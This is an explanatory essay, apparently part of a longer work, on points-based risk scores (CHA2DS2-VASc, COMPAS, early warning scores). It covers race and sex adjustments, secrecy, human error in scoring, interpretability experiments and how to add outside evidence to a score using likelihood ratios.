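Hospitals have also changed tools that aren't points scores. Vyas and colleagues report that clinicians persuaded some institutions to drop the race adjustment from the caesarean calculator and kidney function equations. The older kidney equations multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159 or 1.210, which made their kidneys look healthier. *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* reports that when the Mass General Brigham hospitals adopted a race-neutral equation, one in three of their Black patients moved to a different category.

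### The point for being female

CHA2DS2-VASc, the successor to CHADS2, gives 2 points for being 75 or older and adds 1 point each for being 65 to 74, having vascular disease and being female. The point for being female dates from a scheme that researchers in Birmingham drew up in 1996. In 2024, the European Society of Cardiology recommended CHA2DS2-VA, the same score without that point, for places that have no locally validated alternative.

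*Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA* quotes the guideline's statement that including gender "complicates clinical practice". Another concern was that the score might not suit people who are transgender or nonbinary, or who take gender-affirming hormones. The society gave its recommendation evidence level C, which here means expert consensus.

Another argument is statistical. Teppo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification* that women and men without other risk factors have the same risk of stroke. Being female raises the risk only when another risk factor is present, so some cardiologists call it a "risk modifier". An ordinary points score can't represent this because it adds the point for every woman.

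Doctors had partly worked around the problem by using different cut-offs for women and men. For example, *Assessment of Blood Endothelial Cell Biomarkers in Women and Men* counts a score as low if it is below 3 for a woman or below 2 for a man. The higher cut-off for women cancels the point for being female, so dropping that point and using 2 for everyone would leave every patient in the same category. The point makes a difference only if a doctor uses one cut-off for both sexes or reads a risk directly from the total.

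#### Evidence for and against the point

Teppo and colleagues studied 144,879 Finnish patients and found that CHA2DS2-VASc predicted strokes better in 2007–2008, when women had a higher risk than men. Its advantage shrank over the following decade as the difference between the sexes narrowed.

*Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* compared the two scores in 126,428 British patients who weren't taking anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent clots. These patients had 8,742 strokes and other clots. The scores ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.71 over the years. Women and men at low risk didn't differ, but women with a CHA2DS2-VA score of 2 or more had more strokes than men in the same category.

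The sex point may still be useful even though the AUCs are similar. If women with 3 points had a yearly risk of 5% and men with 3 points had 4%, a table without the sex item would show about 4.5% for both. That would understate the women's risk and overstate the men's, but it might hardly affect the overall ranking of patients.

Champsi and colleagues found that CHA2DS2-VA did better in another British study, of 28,623 women and 50,228 men. However, their main outcome combined strokes and clots with death from any cause. If men die sooner for other reasons, a point for being female would worsen predictions of that outcome even if it improved predictions of strokes.

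The review *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* argues for considering sex because women have a higher risk of stroke even after accounting for other risk factors, and often do worse after a stroke. Some of their risks, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, have no item of their own in the score. The review adds that the point was included partly because doctors have given women too few anticoagulants. Undertreatment is a reason to change what doctors do, but it isn't evidence that an untreated woman is more likely to have a stroke, so using a point to correct it would make the predicted risks less accurate.

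*Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke* reports that, among patients with atrial fibrillation who had had a stroke, 11 of 81 women but only 1 of 80 men had a CHA₂DS₂-VA score of 1 or less, so the new score might not have led doctors to treat them. But those 11 women would have had at most 2 points on the old score, which is also below the women's cut-off of 3, so the result supports treating women at a lower total more than it supports restoring the point for being female. The study was also small and included only people who had had strokes, so it can't show how many women with low scores never have one.

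### COMPAS and its secret formula

Outsiders couldn't check COMPAS in this way, because Northpointe (now equivant), the company that sells it, kept its weights secret. The news organisation ProPublica tried to work out from the scores whether they were biased. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression that predicted which of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, would get a medium or high score instead of a low one.

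After allowing for age, sex, earlier offences, the type of charge and later arrests, being Black added 0.477 to the log-odds of a higher score, about the same as 1.8 earlier offences. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. That figure matches the regression's baseline case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences who faces a felony charge and isn't arrested again. His chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. For a man under 25 with five earlier offences, the same 0.477 raises the chance from 75.5% to 83.3%, which makes a Black defendant only 10% more likely than a white one to get a higher score.

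#### How age could look like race

ProPublica's regression grouped defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and treated age as having the same effect on everyone in a band. Rudin, Wang and Coker argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that this could make an effect of age look like an effect of race. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, according to a 2018 version of the paper, which wrongly described ProPublica's treatment of age as linear. If COMPAS scores fall with age within a band, and Black defendants in that band are younger, the regression may attribute some of the effect of youth to race.

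To find out how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues started from an equation in Northpointe's guide for practitioners. In this equation, the score falls with current age and age at first arrest, and rises with problems such as a history of violence. A person with no such problems who has just been arrested for the first time should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. The researchers plotted raw scores against age. These people should form the lower edge of the plot, which would show the effect of age alone.

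The edge was bent, although the guide implied it would be a straight line. For the general reoffending score, Rudin and colleagues estimated that each year of age lowers the raw score by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.033 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. By this estimate, age alone makes a 44-year-old defendant's raw score 0.83 lower than a 25-year-old's, yet ProPublica's regression put them in the same age band.

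The researchers then subtracted the estimated effect of age from everyone's score and tried to predict what was left. Adding race to the other available facts reduced the typical error of a linear model only from 0.573 to 0.562, and changed the errors of more flexible models very little. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

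A meaningful difference between groups may reduce the typical error only slightly. A gap of about 0.22 in raw score between two groups of equal size would produce the fall in the linear model's error. That is about the same difference that four years of age makes for a young defendant. The analysis shows that ProPublica's estimate could be wrong, but not that the effect of race is zero.

#### What nobody could settle

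Even a real gap wouldn't show that COMPAS uses race. The researchers lacked the 12 items on work and education and the 10 on drug use, and either set might be correlated with race. They also found a man with 22 earlier arrests and the lowest possible score for violence, but they couldn't tell whether someone had entered his record incorrectly.

Northpointe replied that the equation was an informal description for practitioners and left out how the variables were transformed. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker answered, "It is an equation!" Northpointe's reply suggests that they were right about the curve. But Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin, Wang and Coker had counted charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, a relationship between COMPAS scores and criminal history became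 somewhat clearer, so their earlier finding that this relationship was weak may have been partly their mistake.

Critics often said that COMPAS used 137 inputs, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of these are questions about a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. Anyone could settle this disagreement by counting the rows if the points table were published.

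The secrecy also prevented Glenn Rodriguez, the prisoner who lost his chance of parole, from showing that the error on his form had changed his score. Northpointe said that every agency using COMPAS had full access to its workings, but the people being assessed did not. By 2020, according to Rudin and colleagues, the company was trying to publish the model under a patent.

ProPublica had released its data and code, which made its own work easier to check. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in how ProPublica had compiled its two-year reoffending data.

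### Removing an item without removing its influence

A score with no item for race can still produce different results for different races. ProPublica found that among defendants who weren't arrested again, COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of white defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker tested a rule based only on age, which predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false alarm rate was also higher for Black defendants, by about 10 percentage points, which is about half the gap ProPublica found for COMPAS.

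The age rule makes the disagreement easier to understand. Anyone can see that the gap arises because the Black defendants were younger on average, and can then argue about whether courts should use age at all, which publishing the rule doesn't settle.

Some replacements for race are correlated with it. PREVENT, a set of equations for heart disease that leaves out race, uses ZIP code along with kidney health and diabetes, according to Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026). Since American neighbourhoods are often racially segregated, a ZIP code can partly indicate a patient's race. It may also reflect a patient's circumstances better than race does, which is presumably why the designers included it.

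Removing race from an algorithm can make predictions worse for the people the change is meant to help. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) studied an algorithm that used family history, which was less fully reported for Black participants, so a blank entry was weaker evidence that they had no affected relatives. Without an adjustment for race, the algorithm underestimated Black participants' risk. Adjusting for race improved calibration and increased the share of Black participants in the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. If doctors had used the algorithm to decide whom to screen, removing race would have meant offering screening to fewer Black patients.

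MESA's *Heart Disease Risk Score Remains Accurate Without Race/Ethnicity* reports that leaving out race didn't make its heart disease score less accurate. The effect can differ between scores, so designers have to check each one, preferably by comparing predicted and observed risks within each group.

Visible points can also go unchanged for a long time. The heart-failure score dates from 2009, so its 3 points had been in use for over a decade when Vyas and colleagues criticised them. The point for being female lasted even longer, although researchers had questioned it before 2024. Publishing a table lets people challenge an item, but someone still has to examine it, collect evidence and persuade the designers to change it.

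### Gaming

A common argument for secrecy is that people will manipulate a score once they know how it works. Rudin replies in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a score people can game was probably badly designed. With a good one, trying to get a better score would mean making a real improvement. For example, someone who raises their credit score should become more likely to repay a loan.

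This is a reasonable aim, but few scores fully meet it. An input can predict an outcome without causing it. Lipton's borrowers, for example, improve their scores by asking for higher credit limits, which lower their debt ratio. If a lender published the points for debt ratio, it would probably see more such requests, and the ratio would then predict less well.

The danger that people will manipulate a visible score depends on its inputs. Nobody can change their age or erase an old arrest to get a better score. Rudin, Wang and Coker note that criminal records are harder to manipulate than survey answers, which depend on people telling the truth. One COMPAS question asks how hard it is to find a job paying above the minimum wage. A defendant can guess which answer looks better without seeing the formula, so keeping it secret offers little protection. Secrecy probably helps more when the inputs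 are easy to change and their effect is hard to guess, as in fraud detection.

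## Whether people read and add the points correctly

Following a points score, noticing when it is wrong and making better decisions with it are separate abilities, although supporters of these scores often assume that someone who can do the first can also do the other two. A nurse may know exactly what total a chart will give and still not notice that the total makes no sense for this patient.

Researchers usually test understanding by asking people to predict a model's output, which they call simulation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants studied 20 cases with explanations, then predicted which of two classes an AI would choose in 20 more, where guessing would be right half the time. The paper describes this skill as a minimal requirement, because explanations that don't help people predict a model probably won't help them make decisions. It also states that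 people who predict well don't necessarily make better decisions with the model's help.

### The apartment experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested all three abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people from an online work platform. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. About half of each group saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while the rest saw only the predicted price. The two models gave the same rounded price for all but one apartment, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

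The first experiment also included 252 people who had no model. After ten practice apartments, each participant saw twelve new ones. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

The last two apartments were odd. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's predicted price, clearly too much for such a small apartment.

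People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its advice no more closely than people using the eight-input model with hidden weights followed theirs, although both groups would have done better by copying their model's answers. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't.

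| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | harmful for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten | harmful again |
| 3 | 1,000 | people gave their own estimates before seeing the model | no clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | half the people got a warning about odd apartments | harmful without the warning, no clear effect with it |

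Having a model improved people's estimates for ordinary apartments, whether or not they could see its weights. If people are more willing to adopt a simple model whose weights they can see than a black box, that alone could lead to better decisions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. The last two experiments fit this explanation, since the harm disappeared when people had already studied the apartments for themselves, or when they read a message in red that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

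Distraction seems to explain the harm better than the possibility that people trust a formula more once they can see it. In the first experiment, people with the visible two-input model were slightly more confident in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-input model, by 0.25 on a five-point scale. But this difference didn't clearly reappear in the second experiment, while the harm did.

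The two-input model is much like a scoring system, with few inputs and round weights. However, the participants were members of the public, and a doctor may notice an odd patient more quickly than they noticed an odd apartment. Professionals can also misuse visible models. The 2021 version of the paper cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists overtrusted two tools for interpreting models.

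Visible weights did help the researchers. They saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to design the odd apartments, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The doctors who challenged the points for race were also searching a formula for flaws, whereas a nurse filling in a chart has a different job and much less time.

### A newer experiment

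*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes a similar test in which 280 people predicted the demand for bikes. Some had a black-box model, while others had a transparent one with plots of how its inputs affected the prediction. The plots didn't clearly reduce people's errors (p = 0.09), though a small benefit is still possible.

Letting people adjust the model's predictions seemed to help more. According to the paper, this made them more likely to choose the model, which generally predicted better than they did. How much they could adjust the predictions made little difference.

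### Errors on paper charts

Software added the points in these experiments, but staff using a paper chart have to add them themselves. In *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015) checked 16,795 sets of observations from 200 surgical patients on one ward in Oxford. The chart gave points for heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and blood oxygen. A score of 3 on any one sign, or a total of 4 or more, was supposed to trigger an alert.

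Only 65.5% of the sets of vital signs were complete and had the right total. Staff left out temperature in 11.4% of sets but recorded each of the other signs in more than 97%. Even among complete sets, 16.9% contained an error. Of the 1,554 sets that should have triggered an alert, 515 (33.1%) didn't have a score that would trigger one.

Most of the errors began when staff turned a measurement into points, and few came from addition alone. Clifton and colleagues say that errors in the points and errors in the totals were about equally common, but they counted a total as wrong even if the only mistake was in the points that went into it. Of the 2,212 complete sets with an error, 2,114 had the wrong points for at least one vital sign. In the other 98, or about 4%, every sign had the right points but the total was wrong.

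Staff also made errors most often just after a run of 0s ended. They got only 3.0% of sets wrong during a run of three or more totals of 0, but 55.3% of the first sets after such a run, perhaps because they were expecting another 0. These errors matter most because the chart is meant to catch the moment when a stable patient begins to get worse.

When staff recorded an alert that the measurements didn't justify, the next set of measurements justified one 14.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% after a correct score with no alert. Clifton and colleagues conclude that staff were using information that the score left out.

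This may be partly true, but the comparison doesn't allow for how close each patient was to the threshold. A small mistake can cause a false alert when the true total is 3, but it takes a large one when the total is 0. A patient with 3 points is also more likely to need a real alert next time. Comparing patients with the same true total would better show how much the staff had foreseen.

Other audits found similar error rates. *Factors affecting the clinical response to National Early Warning score triggers* (Kolic, McCartney and colleagues, 2014) covers 200 patients on an acute ward in London. Staff miscalculated the score for 18.9% of them and responded inadequately in 25.9% of cases.

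The review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* describes a simulation in which only 11% of trained nurses calculated a modified early warning score correctly. But 53% of the trained nurses measured the patient's breathing rate, compared with 25% of untrained nurses. Learning a score may improve care by reminding people what to check, even if they get the total wrong.

### What electronic calculation changed

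*AutoPEWS* (Lockwood, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared hand-calculated and automatic versions of an early warning score, using 23,514 scores from 5,384 patients at a children's hospital in Colorado. The nurses' points for breathing were consistent with the recorded breathing rate 86% of the time, compared with 99.97% for the software. The software's seven apparent mistakes were errors in the researchers' check.

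The nurses' true error rate was probably higher than 14%, because the check covered only one part of the score and counted only points that were too low. The two versions agreed least on the points for circulation (kappa 0.20) and behaviour (0.23), and more on those for breathing (0.59). A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

Better arithmetic made little difference to the predictions. The AUC for predicting a call to the hospital's rapid response team was 0.01 higher with the automatic score (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). Lockwood and colleagues suspect that nurses who weren't worried about a patient often entered a low score without consulting the scoring rules, and that nurses who were worried sometimes entered a higher score than the rules allowed. If so, the nurses' judgement may have made up for some of their errors. Staff could see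 the hand-calculated score but not the automatic one, so a high hand-calculated score may also have prompted some of the calls it appeared to predict.

Lockwood and colleagues still favour automation. They argue that a score should warn staff before they become concerned, which it can't do if it only starts to rise once a nurse is worried.

A correct total also has to change what people do. Wong, Bonnici and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation*, studied four Oxford hospitals as their wards moved from paper charts to tablets. The tablets calculated the score and displayed the hospital's instructions. The scoring system and the rules stayed the same, including a rule that staff should recheck a patient within an hour of a total of 3 or more.

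The median wait for the next check was 128 minutes on paper and 131 minutes with tablets, both more than twice the limit. Staff rated the tablets as easy to use, but none of the outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, including deaths and length of stay, improved. The wards didn't switch in random order, and only 1,084 of the 12,802 admissions were on paper. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that calculation errors were the main reason for the long waits.

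Software can't correct a bad measurement either. *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals* used five videos with known breathing rates to see how miscounting would affect different scores:

| Score | Cases in which miscounting changed the score |
|---|---|
| SIRS | 8.8% |
| qSOFA | 8.9% |
| National Early Warning Score | 18.2% |
| Modified Early Warning Score | 37.1% |

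SIRS and qSOFA, which doctors use to look for sepsis, have a single cut-off for breathing rate and give either 0 or 1 point. A miscount matters only if it crosses that cut-off. The early warning scores divide breathing rate into several bands, so a miscount is more likely to change the points. Items with fewer bands lose information but are less sensitive to careless measurement.

### Typing errors in long forms

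Rudin uses typing errors as an argument against COMPAS, which requires more than 130 inputs. If people enter 1% of the answers wrongly, she says, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. Assuming that errors are independent, the calculation is:

chance of no errors = 0.99^130 = 0.27

chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.27 = 0.73

So about 73% of forms would have an error, and 69 inputs would be enough for half of forms to have one. With a five-item score, only 4.9% of forms would have an error.

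The 1% rate is hypothetical, and errors are probably not independent. On the Oxford ward, they were far more common when a patient's condition changed. If most typing errors happen in a few rushed interviews, fewer forms will contain an error, but those that do will tend to contain several.

An error on the form also doesn't always change the score much. If equivant is right that most COMPAS questions aren't used in the risk score, many typing errors wouldn't affect it. Even when every question counts, each one carries less weight on average in a longer score.

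Suppose one score has five yes-or-no items worth 1 point each and another has 130 equally weighted items. In both, the items are unrelated and each applies to half of people. For the two scores to spread people out equally, each item in the long score must be worth √(5/130), or about 0.2 points. If each item has a 1% chance of being scored wrongly, about one in 20 totals on the short score would be wrong, usually by a whole point. About three in four totals on the long score would contain an error, but each error would move the total by only 0.2 points. The average squared error would be 0.05 in both cases.

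Short forms therefore don't necessarily produce more accurate totals. Their main advantage is that people can find mistakes more easily, but someone still has to check for them. Rudin, Wang and Coker mention a case in which an error in a transparent score led to the release of a dangerous person, who committed a murder while on bail.

### Seven items, plus or minus two

Rudin also cites George Miller's estimate of 7 ± 2 items in support of short models. The estimate comes from a 1956 paper that drew partly on tests of how many items people could repeat after hearing a list.

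Someone with a printed points table doesn't have to do anything like this, because they read one line at a time and add its points to a running total. A table with 20 lines takes longer than one with five, but it doesn't require much more memory. The limit matters more if people use the score from memory, or if they want to understand how all the inputs work together, which is Rudin's main concern.

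Even for those purposes, seven may be too many. Eight inputs are within Miller's range, but in the first two apartment experiments, people who saw the weights of the eight-input model were the worst at predicting its output. The sleep apnea rule that the doctors misstated had only five items. Neither example shows where the limit is, and the apartment model had other difficulties, such as a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which may have looked like a mistake.

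*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* argues that adding unequal and negative points, such as +5 and −3, takes more mental arithmetic than counting one-point items and may cause errors under time pressure.

The Oxford audit suggests a different reason to favor one-point checklists. Most of the errors there began when staff had to find the right band for a measurement, a step that yes-or-no items remove. Staff rarely went wrong in the addition alone, so making it easier would prevent few errors.

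A checklist whose items are worth equal points can also take more work than it appears to. The same paper includes a checklist for predicting death from cystic fibrosis, in which 2 points mean high risk. One item gives a point if a measure of lung function is at or below 50% of the predicted value, and another gives a point if it is at or below 30%, so a patient at 28% gets 2 points for a single measurement. A third item asks whether lung function has fallen by at least 15% from its best level in five years. Looking up and comparing these figures is harder than adding +5 and −3.

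Rudin, Wang and Coker say that a judge could easily memorise a short model for predicting arrests and use it without a calculator. A pilot study for the apartment experiments makes this believable. After a few examples, people who had seen the two-input model's weights gave estimates close to the model's before seeing its prediction, apparently because they had started to use the weights themselves.

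When software adds the points, nobody needs to remember them to get a total. In *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models*, Profitlich and Sonntag (2019) describe a web page where doctors can build RiskSLIM scores from kidney patients' records. Although the software finds the points and displays the risks, Profitlich and Sonntag still usually aim for models with five to seven inputs.

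A short score can still be useful in this setting, because a doctor who knows the items may notice that a displayed total can't be right for their patient. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the totals and counting how many the doctors catch. The apartment experiments suggest that doctors would catch more errors if they looked at the patient before looking at the score.

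## How to give points to a fact the model never saw

Doctors and judges often have outside information, meaning facts that bear on the outcome but aren't in the model's database. Some of these facts have no box on any form, such as whether a prisoner has a quiet place to live after release. Others are in the file, but only as free text, such as a nurse's note that a patient seems more confused than yesterday. And some are known only to the person deciding, such as what a defendant's sister told the judge that morning.

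These differences affect how well anyone can estimate how many points a fact should get. Researchers can search old notes and count how often a remark preceded a bad outcome. If a fact has no box on the form, someone has to start recording it before researchers can count it. For a private conversation, the judge can rely only on experience.

A fact that was in the database but didn't get a row is different, because the program could have chosen it. RiskSLIM chose the five items in the recidivism score from 48 possible inputs, so a judge who adds points for one of the other 43 is overriding that selection. The judge may still be right, because the program could use only five inputs and a rare fact usually does little to improve a score's overall performance. In the invented mortality score, for example, removing the drug that one patient in 1,000 took hardly changed the AUC, although it was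 worth 4 points for the patients who took it.

### Rudin's argument and the current charge

Rudin argues that black boxes are often incompatible with outside information. Her argument has four steps:

1. People who make high-stakes decisions often know relevant facts that aren't in the database.
2. Some of these facts should raise or lower the estimated risk.
3. The decision-maker therefore has to judge how big the change should be.
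4. This is very difficult when the model is a black box.

Her example is a crime whose circumstances are much worse than the official charge suggests. COMPAS doesn't count even the charge itself.

Northpointe had already explained why it left the charge out. It wrote in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) that a history of violence strongly predicts more violence, but that its research had found a current violent offence unimportant for predicting it. If so, the right adjustment for a violent charge is zero. Rudin and colleagues, who tried to reconstruct COMPAS from its scores, mention a man in the Florida data who was charged with kidnapping, had no earlier crimes and got the lowest possible score. On Northpointe's account, that score could be a fair estimate of his risk, however serious the charge.

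This is only a partial answer to Rudin. Northpointe gave no figures with its explanation, and it made exceptions for domestic and sexual assault, where it considered the current offence "very predictive" and recommended separate tools. Rudin was also asking about the circumstances of one particular crime, and a finding about violent charges in general is weak evidence about those.

COMPAS reports confuse the matter further by including a separate scale for current violence. Rudin and colleagues find this odd, because Northpointe doesn't claim that the scale predicts anything. According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, scales of this kind are only meant to describe the offender. But a judge who sees a high bar for current violence beside a low risk of future violence could easily think that the current violence should raise the risk.

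### The adjustment

Suppose a fact has a likelihood ratio of L, so it is L times as common among people with the outcome as among people without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by L. In a risk score with a multiplier of m, let T be the total including the starting value, which is −1 in the recidivism score and doesn't appear in the printed total. The odds are e^(T/m), so:

new odds = e^(T/m) × L = e^((T + m × ln L)/m)

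The fact is therefore worth m × ln L points.

The formula assumes that the fact is independent of the score's inputs once we know the outcome. Among men who are arrested again, for example, the fact must be as common in those with one earlier arrest as in those with ten. The same must be true among men who aren't arrested again.

Suppose 200 men have a printed total of 1 in the recidivism score, where m is 1. T is then 0, so each man's risk of being arrested again is 50%. Suppose also that a fact, invented for this example, is true of 40% of the men who are arrested again and 20% of the others.

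| | Arrested again | Not arrested | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact present | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Fact absent | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| All | 100 | 100 | 50% |

L is 40%/20%, or 2, and ln 2 is 0.69, so a man for whom the fact is true has a printed total of 1.69 and a risk of 67%. Rounding the adjustment to a whole point would give him a total of 2 and a risk of 73%.

On a scale this coarse, rounding hides a lot. Any fact with a likelihood ratio between about 0.61 and 1.65 rounds to 0 points, and anything from there up to 4.5 rounds to 1. Finer scales do better:

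| Likelihood ratio | Recidivism score (m = 1) | Breast lesion score (m = 3.3) | SAPS II (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −2.3 | −6.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 5.3 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 7.6 | 23.0 |

With the breast lesion score, rounding 2.3 points to 2 makes little difference: a 50% risk rises to 65% instead of 67%. Users of a coarse score can get the same precision by keeping the decimals and reading between two columns of the risk table.

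### When the fact is absent

In the example, men without the fact have a risk of 43%, not 50%. The absence of the fact has a likelihood ratio of 60%/80%, or 0.75, and is worth −0.29 points.

People who adjust a score tend to consider only the facts they see. If the judge adds 0.69 points for the 60 men with the fact and leaves the other 140 at 50%, the average estimate rises to 55%, although only half of the men will be arrested. If the judge adds a whole point instead, the average rises to 57%. Each adjustment may look reasonable, but the judge overestimates the group's risk.

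The size of this error depends on how common the fact is. If it were true of only 2% of those arrested and 1% of the others, its absence would be worth −0.01 points, and the judge could ignore it. The error also depends on how hard anyone has looked for the fact. Suppose the judge hears about it in only half of the cases where it is true, whatever the outcome. Hearing nothing then lowers the risk to 47% and is worth −0.12 points, which makes it weaker evidence than knowing that the fact is absent.

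A related mistake is to take the points from an odds ratio, which published research often reports. An odds ratio compares people who have a fact with people who don't. Here it is 2/0.75, or 2.67, and its logarithm is 0.98. Adding 0.98 points would give a man with the fact a risk of 73%, which is too high. The existing total already describes the average for all men with that score, some of whom have the fact. The judge should therefore use the likelihood ratio, which compares this man with that average.

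### Double counting

Suppose now that the 40% and 20% describe all prisoners, and that the fact (for example, that a man still sees his old associates) is more common among men with long criminal records. Half of the men who are arrested again have many earlier arrests, compared with a fifth of those who are not.

| Group | Fact present, arrested again | Fact present, not arrested | Likelihood ratio | Points |
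|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many earlier arrests | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Few earlier arrests | 20% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| Everyone | 40% | 20% | 2.0 | 0.69 |

The fact is worth less than 0.69 points in both groups. Much of the overall ratio of 2 arises because men with the fact have more earlier arrests, which the score already counts. For a man with many arrests, a total of 2 and a risk of 73%, the fact should raise the risk to 77%, but using the overall ratio would raise it to 84%.

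The points should therefore depend on how much more common the fact is among people with the outcome than among people without it, when both groups have *the same inputs*. *Improving prediction models with new markers* (Nieboer, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2016) defines the ratio this way when adding a blood test to a cancer calculator. Statisticians can estimate it from data that include both the old inputs and the new one. *Comparison of approaches for incorporating new information into existing risk prediction models* (Grill, Ankerst and colleagues, 2017) compared methods that allow for overlap between the old and new inputs with methods that assume there is none. It recommended either a likelihood-ratio method that fits one model to people with and without the outcome, or constrained maximum likelihood.

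A judge at a hearing can't fit a model, but can avoid the worst cases of double counting. The most obvious case is a fact that already has its own row in the score. Many pretrial scores, unlike COMPAS, include the current charge, so a judge who uses one of them and adds points for the charge counts it twice. Facts outside the score can also overlap with each other, like two records of the same missed payment. If a parole officer and a prison chaplain both write that a man is drinking again, and both heard it from his brother, their letters are one piece of evidence.

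The doctor has to be similarly careful when adding points for the 79-year-old who has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets. CHADS2 already gives him a point for high blood pressure, and that point reflects an average over patients who take their tablets and patients who don't. The doctor needs to know how much more common stopping is among patients *with high blood pressure* who go on to have a stroke than among those who don't. If stopping were 1.5 times as common, it would be worth about 1 CHADS2 point and would raise his yearly risk from 8.5% to about 12%.

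### Does the score have to be visible?

This arithmetic doesn't require a visible formula. If a neural network puts a man's risk at 50% and is well calibrated, a fact with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises that risk to 67%, even if nobody can explain how the network works. This is a serious objection to the last step of Rudin's argument.

Points are easier to add, which is useful. According to *Simplifying likelihood ratios* (2002), doctors seldom use likelihood ratios because they need a calculator to convert between probabilities and odds. With a points table, they can add the points and read off the risk. But this isn't a sufficient reply, because the owner of a black box could print its results on a log-odds scale with the same kind of table and reveal nothing about the formula.

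COMPAS does fail the objection's condition, because its main output is a score from 1 to 10 rather than a probability. The score shows how a defendant compares with a reference group that the local agency chooses. A 4 means about 30% of the group look less risky and 60% look more risky. Before a judge could apply a likelihood ratio, someone would have to find out what share of local defendants with a 4 are arrested again. An agency with good records could do this without seeing the formula.

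#### Knowing what the model has counted

A bare probability doesn't show whether the model has already used the fact. If it hasn't, and nothing it used overlaps with the fact, the man's risk is 67%. If it has used the fact properly, his risk is still 50%. A judge who doesn't know which is true can only say the risk is probably somewhere between the two.

Publishing the list of inputs would solve much of this problem without simplifying the model. Rudin accepts that when a model is complicated but not secret, "we at least know what variables it uses". A list works less well if it is very long, because some combination of 130 answers may stand in for the fact. It also fails if the model reads free text, since a user can't tell which remarks in a long file influenced the result.

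Visible points help a judge notice when a new fact overlaps with facts already scored, but they don't remove the overlap. The recidivism table shows that earlier arrests count, which should make a judge wonder whether "still sees his old associates" adds much. But only data on the new fact can show that its likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.2 among men with many arrests.

#### Having something to compare with

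A visible score also lets the user compare a new fact with items that already have points. Few judges could say whether a fact has a likelihood ratio of 2 or 4, but they may find it easier to say whether it is about as worrying as a fifth earlier arrest, which is worth 1 point, or only half as worrying.

The points on a row compare people who have the item with people who don't, as an odds ratio does. A judge who correctly placed the invented fact among the rows would therefore give it 0.98 points, and would then have to give everyone −0.29 points to keep the average right. A man with the fact would get a net 0.69 points, which is correct. The judge also has to remember that a single row may show only part of an input's effect, as with the two rows for earlier arrests.

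If people are allowed to run a black box, they can get some of these comparisons by changing one input, such as the number of arrests, and seeing how far the log-odds move. But they have to repeat this for each case, because the effect may depend on the other inputs. Outsiders can't do this with COMPAS because they can't run the model.

Some lenders' explanations are even less informative. A bank might tell an applicant that he would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Rudin says such explanations are also hard to combine with outside information, because the smallest change that would reverse the decision can differ from person to person. A loan officer who knows that the applicant is about to start a better job learns only that, in this case, the job would have to offset $1,000 of debt for him to qualify.

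A short score omits more facts than a long model does, which is partly why users need to adjust it. If a black box with 130 inputs has already used one of those facts correctly, its user has less to add and fewer chances to make a mistake.

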